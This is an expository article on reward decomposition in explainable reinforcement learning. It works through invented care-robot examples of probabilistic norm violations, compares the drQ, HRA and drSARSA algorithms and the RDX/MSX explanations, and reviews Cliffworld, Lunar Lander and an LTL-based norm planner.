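# Explaining probabilistic trade-offs between norm violations with reward decomposition

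## A robot whose every option may break a norm

Reward decomposition is a method in explainable reinforcement learning, a field that tries to make the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents understandable to people. These agents learn by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward that is higher for better results. Designers usually combine everything they care about into one reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected total reward. With reward decomposition, the agent keeps a separate reward and expected total for each concern, so a person can see which concerns favoured an action and which counted against it.

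For a robot that works among people, many of those concerns are norms, which are rules the robot should follow, such as not injuring anyone, not intruding on private space, and bringing medicine on time. A norm violation is an event or state that breaks a norm. Sometimes every option risks a violation, and some planners explicitly account for this. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) describes a self-driving car planner that, when the stakes justify some disregard for traffic norms, ranks the non-compliant plans and prefers those with the lowest penalty.

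*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how separate totals are useful. A household robot has run into a vase and destroyed it, and the owner asks why it did not swerve. If the robot has only one total, it can answer that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451, from which the owner learns almost nothing. If it has one total per concern, it can answer that swerving would have cut the chance of breaking the vase to practically zero but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then object that the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, which is an error of prediction. Or the owner can accept the prediction but object that a 0.5% chance of bumping into the dog, which would probably have come to no harm, was a risk worth taking to save the vase.

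However, that answer is about a dog that was not hit, while the owner is looking at a broken vase. Without uncertainty, each action has one result, and an explanation can point to it. Under uncertainty, the robot chooses between chances of violations, but the people around it see only one result, which may not have been the likely one. "Nobody got hurt" does not explain why a robot took a risky route, because it would have made the same choice on a day when somebody did get hurt. An explanation of the choice has to give the chances of violations before the robot acted, both for the route it took and for the routes it did not take.

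Philosophers have studied how to defend a choice of this kind after it turns out badly. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) adapts a procedure by Sven Ove Hansson for machines. Hansson's example offers a choice between an apple and a coin toss, where heads wins a holiday in Hawaii and tails wins nothing. Someone who tosses and loses gets the worst result on offer but can still defend the choice well, since there was an even chance of something far better than an apple. Taking the apple is harder to defend because it gives up that chance. In this procedure, the machine imagines looking back on each option from each of its possible outcomes, and seeks an option that is defensible from all of them, given what it knew at the start. Onlookers may still reject the defence, because people are prone to outcome bias, which means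 judging the quality of a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing to what the decider could know.

### The terms, with their formulas

Most systems that compute such choices model the robot's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent chooses an action at each step. The transition probability $T(s,a,s')$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each such transition.

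A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a randomised policy chooses by chance. Randomising can be mathematically better when there are several objectives, but it is ethically problematic. Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object to having their medicines chosen at random. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) excludes randomised policies from its planner, partly for simplicity and partly because chance is arguably not an acceptable basis for an ethical decision.

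The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards and costs count for less, by multiplying those $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected total discounted reward from taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards.

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k+1}\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\ a_t=a,\ \pi\Big]$$

Here $r_{t+k+1}$ is the reward that arrives $k$ steps after the present one, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that may happen.

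Severity is a number $w_n$ for how bad a violation of norm $n$ is if it happens, whatever its probability. For a single decision, if $p_n(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ breaks norm $n$, the expected violation cost is

$$C(a)=\sum_{n} p_n(a)\,w_n .$$

The violation cost of one course of events is $\sum_t \gamma^t W_t$, where $W_t$ is the sum of the severities of the norms that the robot breaks at step $t$. The expected violation cost is the average of that sum. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, plan with a total of this form, but call the severities weights. Reward is the negative of cost, so if only violations matter, the action value is the negative of the expected violation cost.

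Discounting is somewhat questionable here. Kasenberg and Scheutz use it because a robot that runs forever could otherwise accumulate an infinite cost, and they set $\gamma$ to 0.99 in their tests. At that rate, an injury a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an injury now. It is hard to see why a person who gets hurt later should matter less, and they concede that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable. The alternatives they consider also have problems. A fixed end date also gives too little weight to later violations, and an average cost per step gives temporary violations no weight.

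The action value splits exactly into one term for each type of reward, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) gives the split as $Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q^{\pi}_{c}(s,a)$, where $c$ is the reward type. Giving each norm its own reward therefore gives it its own term. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses a related idea, in which a function scores compliance with each norm as 0 or −1 at each step and the agent uses such signals to compute each action's expected violations.

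### A care robot with medicine to deliver

This example and its numbers are invented. A care robot must deliver medicine that is due, and it has three options. It can cross the crowded ward, with a 2% chance of injuring someone (severity 100). It can go through private rooms, which is certain to intrude on privacy (severity 3) and carries a 0.1% chance of injury. Or it can wait until the ward empties, which is certain to make the medicine late (severity 6). The consequences all occur close together in time, so the calculations leave out the discount factor.

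| Option | Injury (severity 100) | Privacy intrusion (severity 3) | Late medicine (severity 6) | Expected violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the ward | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Go through private rooms | 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 6 |

A weighted sum is a decision rule that multiplies each norm's expected violations by a weight and adds up the results. The last column gives this sum with the severities as weights, and under this rule the robot crosses the ward. The middle columns show why, since the ward's penalty is 1.9 higher than the private rooms' for injury but 3 lower for privacy. A list of such differences is a reward difference explanation (RDX), and a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) keeps the fewest differences needed to justify the choice.

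A critic can use the columns to dispute either the probability of a violation or its severity, as the owner of the vase could. Someone who thinks the robot underrates the danger of the ward has to argue that the chance of injury is above 3.1%, since the ward has the lowest total up to that point. A critic who accepts the 2% but thinks injury deserves a higher number has to put its severity above roughly 158 before the private rooms have a lower total than the ward. Neither threshold can be worked out from the totals of 2, 3.1 and 6 alone.

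But no trip ever costs 2. The ward costs nothing on 98 trips out of a hundred and 100 on the other two, and the person on the floor has no use for the average. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) makes the same point about a patient who must choose a treatment, and who cares about that one outcome and not about the overall average. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two things one might maximise. With a utility function $u$ that turns results into a single score, and $\mathbf{G}$ for the discounted rewards of one run, with one entry per objective, the candidates are

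$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big].$$

The left-hand formula scores the average of many runs. The right-hand formula scores each run and then averages the scores, which suits a person who gets only one run. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example where the two formulas produce very different results. In it, a policy does better on average on both objectives but has zero utility in every run. This can happen when utility is the product of the two objectives and each run achieves only one of them.

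For a weighted sum the formulas agree, so the care robot's 2 is the same either way. They differ once large harms count more than proportionally. Suppose the badness of a trip is the square of its total harm. Squaring the average harm gives 4 for the ward, 9.61 for the rooms and 36 for waiting, so the ward is still the best option. With the same probabilities and severities, squaring the harm of each possible trip and then averaging gives 200 for the ward, 19.6 for the rooms and 36 for waiting, so the robot should go through the rooms.

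### Other rules, other routes

All three options are Pareto-optimal, meaning that none can be improved on one concern without losing on another. Switching from one to another always means doing worse on at least one norm. A detour through the same rooms with a 0.5% chance of injury would be ruled out because it has no advantage over the direct way. Pareto-optimality can therefore eliminate some options, but it does not determine which of the three to choose.

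A lexicographic order is a decision rule that compares options on the most important norm first and uses the next norm only to break ties. If injury comes first, the robot waits, because 0 is lower than both 0.1 and 2, and the lateness of the medicine is not considered. A weighted sum would give the same result if the severity of injury were raised above 3,000, but only for these particular numbers. If the chance of injury in the private rooms were ten times smaller, the severity would have to be ten times larger, so no fixed weight can reproduce strict priority across all probabilities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) treats the general problem and identifies a condition under which no single reward number can capture a person's preferences. Strict priority also excludes an option for any loss on a higher-ranked norm, however small. The rule in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement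 Learning* (2022) relaxes this with a tolerance for each objective, here called slack, which is the loss on a higher-ranked norm that the rule allows before it excludes an option.

The private rooms are the best option under a rule that considers only bad cases. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst share of outcomes, and for the worst 5% it is 40 for the ward, 5 for the rooms and 6 for waiting. A cap on the chance of injury can also favour the rooms. Kolker and colleagues report in the 2023 paper that Hansson finds it too restrictive to forbid every action that has any chance of breaking a rule, and that a common suggestion is to forbid only those whose chance exceeds some limit. A limit of 1% excludes the ward, and the rooms have a lower cost than waiting. The right limit is open to debate, and if it varies with the benefits of the action, the rule becomes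 more like a weighted sum again.

Another approach is to drop the severities, which are the least reliable numbers in the table. Kolker and colleagues object, in the 2025 paper, that if an injury has a utility of −10 and a death −100, ten injuries equal one death, which few people believe. By the care robot's numbers, about 33 privacy intrusions are as bad as one injury. Their version of hypothetical retrospection criticises an option, seen from one of its outcomes, if that outcome breaks a rule that a rival's outcome does not and the option was more likely than the rival to break it. If each norm is a separate rule, crossing the ward is open to this criticism only in the 2% of cases where someone gets hurt, while the rooms and waiting are always open to it. So the robot crosses the ward. Unfortunately, it would also do so if the injury were fatal, unless somebody ranks the norms, which the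 2025 version allows.

A planner that keeps the columns apart can show them when it explains such a choice, but a planner that ranks its norms doesn't use the last column, so a bar chart of expected costs would misrepresent how it decided. Some explanations leave the costs out. Milani and colleagues mention an approach that compares chances of success, such as 85% for one action against 38% for another. For the care robot, the chance of breaking no norm would be 98% for the ward and zero for the alternatives. Those figures are correct, but they leave out that the remaining 2% is the chance of an injury. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes a method that presents the best, the worst and the most probable future, which would show the injury but not, by itself, how rare it is.

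The other question is who the explanation makes sense to. The table was made for an engineer who wants to correct a severity value. A nurse deciding whether to let the robot back on the ward and the person it knocked over each need something different, and there is little evidence on how well explanations serve them. Of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey that fall squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 tested their method in a study with users.

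## Splitting an agent's value by type of reward in Cliffworld and Lunar Lander

The care robot's table was easy to fill in because the example gave every probability and the robot made only one decision. A learning agent has to estimate such numbers from experience, and each estimate depends on what the agent will do later. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, showed how an agent can learn one column per concern so that the columns still add up to the total it uses to choose actions. They also introduced the RDX and the MSX. Most later work on explaining actions by their expected rewards builds on this idea, and Saulières counts ten such works, eight of which use reward decomposition.

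### One reward and one value per concern

The agent receives a vector of rewards at each step, with one entry for each reward type $c$ in a set $C$. The ordinary reward is the sum of the entries.

$$\vec{R}:S\times A\to\mathbb{R}^{|C|},\qquad R(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}R_c(s,a)$$

The component value $Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$ is the action value computed from rewards of type $c$ alone. These components add up to the full action value, which takes one line to prove, and the agent still maximises the total.

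$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{c}R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{c}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_c Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

The middle step works only because every term averages over the same futures, so the same policy $\pi$ has to produce all of them. Choosing the best action does not split in this way. For two reward types,

$$\max_a\big[Q_1(s,a)+Q_2(s,a)\big]\;\le\;\max_a Q_1(s,a)+\max_a Q_2(s,a),$$

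and the two sides are equal only if a single action is best for both types. When norms conflict, there is no such action, so an algorithm that optimises each component separately will be too optimistic.

### Three ways to learn the components

Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three algorithms that use the same update rule. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r_c$ and reaches state $s'$, it moves its estimate slightly towards the reward plus the discounted value of $s'$.

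$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\big[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. The algorithms differ only in the next action $a'$ that they use in this rule. Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) uses the action with the highest total value across all reward types. The hybrid reward architecture (HRA), which other researchers designed to speed up learning, uses the best action for type $c$ alone. drSARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, including random actions taken to explore.

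Extending the care robot example shows the difference. Suppose the robot enters a corridor where its next move must break a norm, either by intruding on a private room (cost 3) or by delivering the medicine late (cost 6). Entering the corridor has no cost of its own, and the example again leaves out the discount factor. The last column of the table gives the costs that each algorithm eventually learns for entering the corridor if the robot acts at random 10% of the time to explore.

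| Algorithm | Next action $a'$ in the update for type $c$ | Behaviour that the components describe | Learned cost (privacy, lateness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| drQ | $\arg\max_a\sum_{c}Q_c(s',a)$ | The best policy overall | (3, 0) |
| HRA | $\arg\max_a Q_c(s',a)$ | A different policy for each type | (0, 0) |
| drSARSA | The action the agent takes next | The policy with its random exploration | (2.85, 0.30) |

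HRA estimates the privacy cost as if the robot will be late, and the lateness cost as if it will intrude. Both costs come out at 0, but the robot must break at least one of the two norms. drQ first finds the action with the lowest total cost, which is intruding, and then updates both components for that action.

HRA's error also leads to bad decisions. Suppose the robot could call a nurse instead of entering the corridor, at a penalty of 2. HRA estimates the corridor's penalty as 0, so the robot enters and incurs a penalty of 3. It would still enter if both penalties in the corridor were a hundred times higher. Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that HRA's policy can be arbitrarily bad even after unlimited training.

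The error in drSARSA is milder. Half of the random moves make the medicine late, so drSARSA's lateness penalty includes a 5% chance of delay that disappears once the robot stops exploring. Reducing exploration would shrink this error, but an explanation also needs good values for the actions that the agent rejects, and the agent can learn those only by trying them.

The main theoretical result is that drQ's components converge to the correct values. Summing the drQ update over all types gives ordinary Q-learning for the total, so the standard proofs show that the total converges. Those proofs are harder to apply to the components because they rely on contraction, meaning that each update, on average, brings the estimates closer to a fixed point. The component updates do not appear to have this property early in learning, while the best overall action can still change. Juozapaitis and colleagues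 show that they do have it after a finite number of updates, and that the fixed point is the set of correct component values for the optimal policy.

The theorem needs the usual Q-learning conditions. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, the learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace, and a table must hold a separate entry for each state and action. Ties are also a problem for explanations. If lateness also had a penalty of 3, (3, 0) and (0, 3) would describe two equally good policies, and the answer to which norm the robot expects to break would depend on how the software settles ties.

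Large environments need neural networks instead of tables, and the theorem does not cover neural networks. For these environments, Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted the deep Q-network (DQN), which trains a network on stored past experience. Their version, drDQN, has a separate output for each reward type but still picks the next action by their total.

### The smallest explanation that justifies a choice

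A robot with ten norms has ten component values for every action, which is a lot to read. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) introduced the idea of giving only as many reasons as are needed to justify a choice. It used two MDPs whose probabilities were already available, so no learning was involved. One was for advising computer science students on which courses to take, and the other was for prompting people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands.

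The method rewrites the value of a policy as a sum over states, where each state $s$ contributes its expected (and possibly discounted) number of visits $\lambda(s)$ times the reward $\rho$ there.

$$V^{\pi}(s_0)=\sum_{s}\lambda(s)\,\rho(s,\pi(s))$$

States with the same reward can share one term, and a sentence template turns each term into words. In the handwashing example, the system recommended doing nothing because this would lead to clean, dry hands "about 0.71 times", more than any other action. An explanation is sufficient if its terms prove that the recommended action is the best one, even if every omitted term takes the lowest reward it could have. With the terms in order of usefulness, the explanation keeps the first $k$, where $k$ is the smallest number that satisfies

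$$\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i r_i+\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i r_i^{\min}>Q(s_0,a)\quad\text{for every other action } a .$$

These explanations were short. In the handwashing problem, none of 382 randomly generated starting states needed more than six of the 19 possible terms. Explanations were longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

However, the worst-case assumption works poorly when the rewards include a severe harm. If an explanation of the care robot's choice to cross the ward omits "nobody gets hurt on 98% of trips", the assumption counts an injury on those trips as well, which adds 98 to the cost. Omitting punctual delivery adds 6, and omitting the absence of intrusion adds 3. The ward's cost of 2 has to stay below the private rooms' 3.1, so the explanation needs all three terms. All three favor the ward, and the 2% chance of injury is only implied by the 98%.

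Khan and colleagues also tested the course advice on 37 students, who each saw three of the system's explanations. The students said they understood 65 of the 111 explanations without further information. They initially disagreed with 26 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds about nine of those. In most of the other cases, the decision depended on something outside the model, such as the student's interests or career plans. Students also kept asking why the system recommended its option over one they preferred.

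### Reward differences and the two MSX sets

The RDX is a direct answer to that question. For a chosen action $a_1$ and an alternative $a_2$, its entry for reward type $c$ is

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive difference is an advantage of $a_1$ and a negative one is a disadvantage. Juozapaitis and colleagues draw these differences as a bar chart with one bar per type of reward. Differences are more useful than the values because a type of reward can have a large value and still be irrelevant to the choice. If every route to a patient passed through private rooms, each would have a long privacy bar, but privacy would not explain why the robot took one route over another.

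The MSX then consists of the critical bars. Let $d$ be the total magnitude of the disadvantages. The set $\text{MSX}^+$ is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds $d$.

$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|,\qquad \text{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\ \ \text{such that}\ \sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

The set $\text{MSX}^-$ shows why all of those advantages are necessary. Removing the smallest advantage from $\text{MSX}^+$ leaves a total, $v$, that is just too small to justify the choice. $\text{MSX}^-$ is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs $v$.

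$$v=\sum_{c\in \text{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in \text{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c,\qquad \text{MSX}^{-}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\ \ \text{such that}\ \sum_{c\in M}-\Delta_c>v$$

Software can find both sets quickly by adding bars from longest to shortest until the sum is large enough. If $a_1$ is better on every type of reward, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty, although the strict inequality, taken literally, would still require one advantage.

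The care robot's ward route ($a_1$) differs from the route through the private rooms ($a_2$) by +3 on privacy, −1.9 on injury and 0 on lateness. The total disadvantage $d$ is 1.9, and privacy alone exceeds it, so $\text{MSX}^+$ is privacy. Without privacy nothing remains, so $v$ is 0, and $\text{MSX}^-$ is injury. The robot crosses the ward because avoiding an intrusion outweighs the higher risk of injury. Unlike the older format, which gave three pieces of good news, this explanation includes the risk.

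With only two nonzero bars, the MSX includes both. Suppose instead that the chosen route has advantages of 3 on privacy, 2 on noise and 0.5 on battery use, and disadvantages of 3.4 on injury and 0.6 on lateness. The disadvantages add up to 4. Privacy alone doesn't outweigh them, but privacy and noise together do, at 5. Injury by itself outweighs privacy, which is enough to show that noise is needed. The MSX therefore consists of privacy and noise against injury, and battery use and lateness are not part of it.

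Shortening explanations this way is risky for norms because the MSX ranks disadvantages by their expected loss. If the disadvantage of 0.6 were an extra one-in-10,000 chance of killing a patient, with a severity of 6,000, the MSX would still leave it out, though most people would want to know about it. A designer could require certain norms to appear in every explanation, but the result would no longer be minimal.

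### Checking the components in Cliffworld

An explanation of this kind depends on accurate component values, and for most agents nobody knows the true ones. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore began with Cliffworld, a grid small enough to solve exactly. The agent moves up, down, left or right through cells that can contain a cliff (−10), a monster (−20 in the paper's text but −2 in a caption), gold bars (+10) or treasure (+1 for one chest and +15 for the other). Each of these is a separate reward type. An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. Under the best policy, the agent goes around the cliffs and along their edge to the larger treasure.

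They trained drDQN and network versions of drSARSA and HRA, and averaged the learning curves over five runs. At each stage of training, they computed the exact component values of the agent's current policy from the known rules of the grid, and measured the average error of the learned values. The error fell to nearly zero for drDQN and drSARSA, and both found the best policy. HRA's error stayed large, and it failed at the task. These results are for a version of the grid without randomness, but the paper reports similar results with random movement errors. So drSARSA's theoretical flaw did little harm here, at least by this measure.

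In the cell directly below the larger treasure, the agent should go up and collect it, but HRA moved right into a wall and stayed in that cell until the episode ended. HRA gave the actions similar treasure values, but it added an extra gold value to every action that did not end the episode. Its gold component assigns values as if the agent would later fetch the gold among the cliffs, while its treasure component does so as if the agent would later take the treasure. Taking the treasure ends the episode and rules out collecting gold later, so going up looked worse than waiting. With a discount factor of 0.99, one wasted step reduces a treasure of 15 by only 0.15, so even a small value for gold the agent never collects is enough to make it wait.

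In this example, HRA's bars accurately show how the agent chose its action, since it did pick the one with the highest sum, but they are wrong about what would happen, because the agent never fetched any gold. An engineer looking for a bug needs to know how the agent chose, and the gold bar shows where the problem is. But a patient who is told that a robot expects no intrusion on her privacy needs that to be true. drQ is useful because its bars are accurate in both ways once its values have converged.

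### What drove the decisions in Lunar Lander

In the Lunar Lander simulation, the agent lands a spacecraft by firing its main engine, its left engine, its right engine, or nothing. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100, and there is one fuel penalty for the main engine and another for the side engines. Landings are rare early in training, so the simulation also gives shaping rewards, which guide the agent towards the goal. Juozapaitis and colleagues split the shaping rewards into four types, based on the craft's angle, the contact of its legs with the ground, its distance from the landing pad, and its speed.

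drDQN and drSARSA learned to land safely and consistently. The surprise was in their reasons. Shaping rewards almost entirely determined their decisions, even near the landing pad, where Juozapaitis and colleagues expected avoiding a crash to matter most. In their example, the MSX for firing the main engine instead of doing nothing consisted mostly of speed and distance from the pad. They see this as something a designer needs to know, since the designer cares about landings, and shaping is only a means to that end.

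MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found much the same using a different algorithm and measure in a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls. Their measure, influence, estimates how far the agent's action would shift if one component were missing. The influence of crashing started high, then fell over ten training runs, while position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout. They suggest that the agent may rely too much on shaping.

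A less worrying interpretation, which neither paper tests, is that the crash bar is short because the pilot can correct a bad move a moment later. An action value covers one action now and the agent's usual policy afterwards, so a move that a competent pilot can correct barely changes the chance of a crash, even if the pilot is avoiding crashes all the time. For a robot among people, a short injury bar could mean that nobody is in danger, or that its value estimate assumes it will swerve in time. The bar alone doesn't distinguish these cases, though the difference might matter a lot to a bystander.

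HRA never learned to land. It effectively crashed on purpose, by flying out of the frame or toppling over. Its RDX showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing an engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. HRA optimised each penalty component separately, which favoured ending the episode early to avoid further penalties.

The decomposition also exposed an error in training. Under HRA, some components had large positive values even though their rewards could only be penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, the standard optimisation method they used, which can produce small positive values early in training that later updates amplify. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a related fault in their own agent, whose predicted crash penalty stayed near zero and was sometimes positive. When they forced the prediction to stay negative, the agent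 flew no better, but its values were easier to interpret. The same check would work for any norm whose reward is zero or negative. A positive value for injury, for example, is a sign of faulty learning and should not be used in an explanation.

### Where the components come from

These explanations depend on someone dividing the reward into types that mean something to people. In Lunar Lander the simulator already added up separate terms, so the researchers only had to expose them. Norms are also a favourable case, since a designer usually writes them down one by one. If the reward leaves out career plans, as it did for the students in Khan and colleagues' study, the bar chart cannot show them, and a person who cares about them will find the explanation irrelevant.

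Some researchers have tried to find the components automatically. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) reported that existing methods either needed prior knowledge of the environment or split the reward without it and performed worse. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents R-Mask, a method that is given only the total reward. It trains neural networks to select a set of parts of the game screen for each component and to predict a partial reward from each set. The partial rewards must add up to the real reward. Training also favors small sets that overlap little, so that one component cannot account for everything.

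Lu and colleagues tested R-Mask on two Atari games. In *Gopher*, where the agent earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole, R-Mask scored 14.54, against 15.62 for ordinary reward decomposition with known components. The selected parts of the screen followed relevant objects such as the gopher, which ordinary reward bars do not show. To measure how much of the decision these parts captured, they checked how often the agent would choose the same action from those parts alone. It did so about 85% of the time in *Gopher* but only 66% in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the sources of reward depend on each other.

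Learned components, however, come without labels. Lu and colleagues worked out by hand, after training, which component was the gopher reward. This is manageable with two components in a simple game. For a robot, nothing in the training objective guarantees that a component will correspond to a norm. A component that mixed some injuries with some late deliveries could be useless to a nurse, even if the components summed exactly to the total.

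*TalkToAgent* (2025) takes the opposite approach and starts from the names. A language model receives the code of the reward function and a short description of the system, then returns new code that produces one reward per component, and a list of concise names. This saves the designer some work if the reward has several meaningful terms in the code. An engineer can check automatically that the new rewards always add up to the original one. It is harder to check whether the names are fair descriptions, and a wrong name would mislead people more than no name.

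Other work keeps the components fixed and lets people change their weights. If the reward is a weighted sum with weights $w_c$, the action value under a policy $\pi$ is $\sum_c w_c Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$, so changing a weight doesn't require recomputing the component values. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) values football players' actions this way. Its weights for shots, lost possession and time with the ball near the opponent's goal are heuristic, and an analyst can change them afterwards to see how the ranking of actions shifts.

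For the care robot, this would let a ward manager raise the severity of intrusion and see the result at once. But MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the components describe one learned policy, not what the agent would do after retraining with the new weights. In the corridor example, suppose the manager raises the severity of intrusion from 3 to 10. Reweighting drQ's components gives a penalty of 10 for entering the corridor, because those components describe a robot that intrudes. A retrained robot would be late instead, with a penalty of 6. Reweighting would therefore wrongly rank an alternative with a penalty of 8 above the corridor. It is reliable only if the new weights would not change the robot's later choices.

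*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) split an agent's value by future time step instead of by reward type.

### Learning errors and other decision rules

Even with the right components, the values are estimates. The check in Cliffworld was possible only because the grid was tiny and its rules were known, which isn't true of a hospital ward. Engineers can instead compare predictions with the rewards the agent later receives. MacGlashan and colleagues did this in Lunar Lander and found that the landing component's prediction went flat near the end of an episode, when it should have kept rising. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward, and the agent's inputs did not change during the wait. Adding an input for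 the time since the craft stopped moving fixed most of the error.

Learning many values is also harder than learning one, and this can make the agent perform worse. MacGlashan and colleagues compared a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, with decomposed versions of it on eight simulated control tasks. A simple decomposed version did significantly worse and needed two corrections to match the original. One correction resembles drQ in choosing by the total instead of by each component separately. Soft actor-critic trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating values. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component worked badly, and using all the components from the network with the lower total worked better.

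The agent must also choose its actions by the sum of the components. Each component can be any function of the situation, so an injury penalty could rise steeply with the robot's speed. But this condition excludes decision rules that rank norms or cap the chance of a violation.

Under the 1% cap on the chance of injury, for example, the care robot goes through the private rooms. The rooms' advantage over the ward on injury does not outweigh their disadvantage on privacy, so there is no MSX, and the engineer at least notices that something is off. If the chance of injury in the ward were 4%, the rooms' advantage on injury would be 3.9, and the software would produce a normal MSX in which injury outweighs privacy. A nurse who read it would probably conclude that a serious enough intrusion would have sent the robot across the ward, when in fact the robot would have waited.

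## A vacuum robot that interrupts a phone call to prevent an injury

Kasenberg and Scheutz built a planner for a simulated world with chance events. It decides by adding up penalties, so reward bars can describe its choices faithfully, but it does not explain them. They leave the justification of questionable behaviour to future work, though their numbers are simple enough to work out an explanation by hand. In the most interesting case, a cleaning robot interrupts a phone call because there is broken glass on the floor.

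### Norms as formulas, and the price of suspending one

Kasenberg and Scheutz write each norm in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The formula $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true now and at every later step, and $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ means that $\varphi$ stays true until $\psi$ becomes true. The robot has four norms, given here in slightly simplified notation.

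| Norm | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | $\mathbf{G}\ \textit{roomsClean}$ | 1 |
| Do not get damaged | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{robotDamaged}$ | 200 |
| Do not injure humans or allow them to be injured | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{injured}(x)$ for every human $x$ | 40,000 |
| Do not talk to humans while they are speaking | $\mathbf{G}\,(\neg\textit{talk}\ \mathbf{U}\,\neg\textit{talking}(h))$ for every human $h$ | 5 |

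One reason to use logic is that a robot can answer blame only by referring to explicit norms. Another is that a norm may depend on the past. For example, whether medicine is late depends on when somebody asked for it, but an ordinary reward for a single transition does not depend on that request time.

Software translates each formula into an automaton, which moves between a fixed number of states according to what is true in the world at each step. The automaton for the damage norm needs only two states, "intact" and "violated". Damage moves it to "violated", where it stays permanently.

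Earlier planners of this kind chose the policy with the highest probability of satisfying every formula. All of the cleaning robot's policies are equally good by that measure, because the human keeps making messes and the robot has to stop to recharge, so the probability that all rooms are always clean is zero whatever the robot does.

Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend a norm for one step. The automaton then stays in its current state, as if the step had not happened, and the robot receives a penalty equal to the norm's weight. If the robot scratches itself at step 5 and suspends the damage norm for that step, the penalty is 200 (discounted), and the norm applies again from step 6.

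*Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) defines violation cost without automata. The violation cost of a course of events $\tau$ for a norm $\varphi$ is the discounted size of the smallest set of time steps $J$ that must be omitted for the rest to obey the norm. The total violation cost is the weighted sum of these costs over all norms.

$$\mathrm{Viol}_{\varphi}(\tau)=\min_{J:\ \tau\setminus J\,\models\,\varphi}\ \sum_{t\in J}\gamma^{t},\qquad \mathrm{Viol}(\tau)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Viol}_{\varphi_i}(\tau)$$

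The planner minimises the expected total in an enlarged MDP. Each state combines a state of the world with the current state of every automaton, and each action combines a physical action with a choice to keep or suspend each norm. The planner repeatedly updates the expected total for each state from those of the states that may follow, until the values converge.

The planner outputs the set of best actions in each state. A second algorithm can choose among them to pursue another goal, so norms take priority over the robot's other goals. Cleaning affects this robot's plan only because it is one of the norms.

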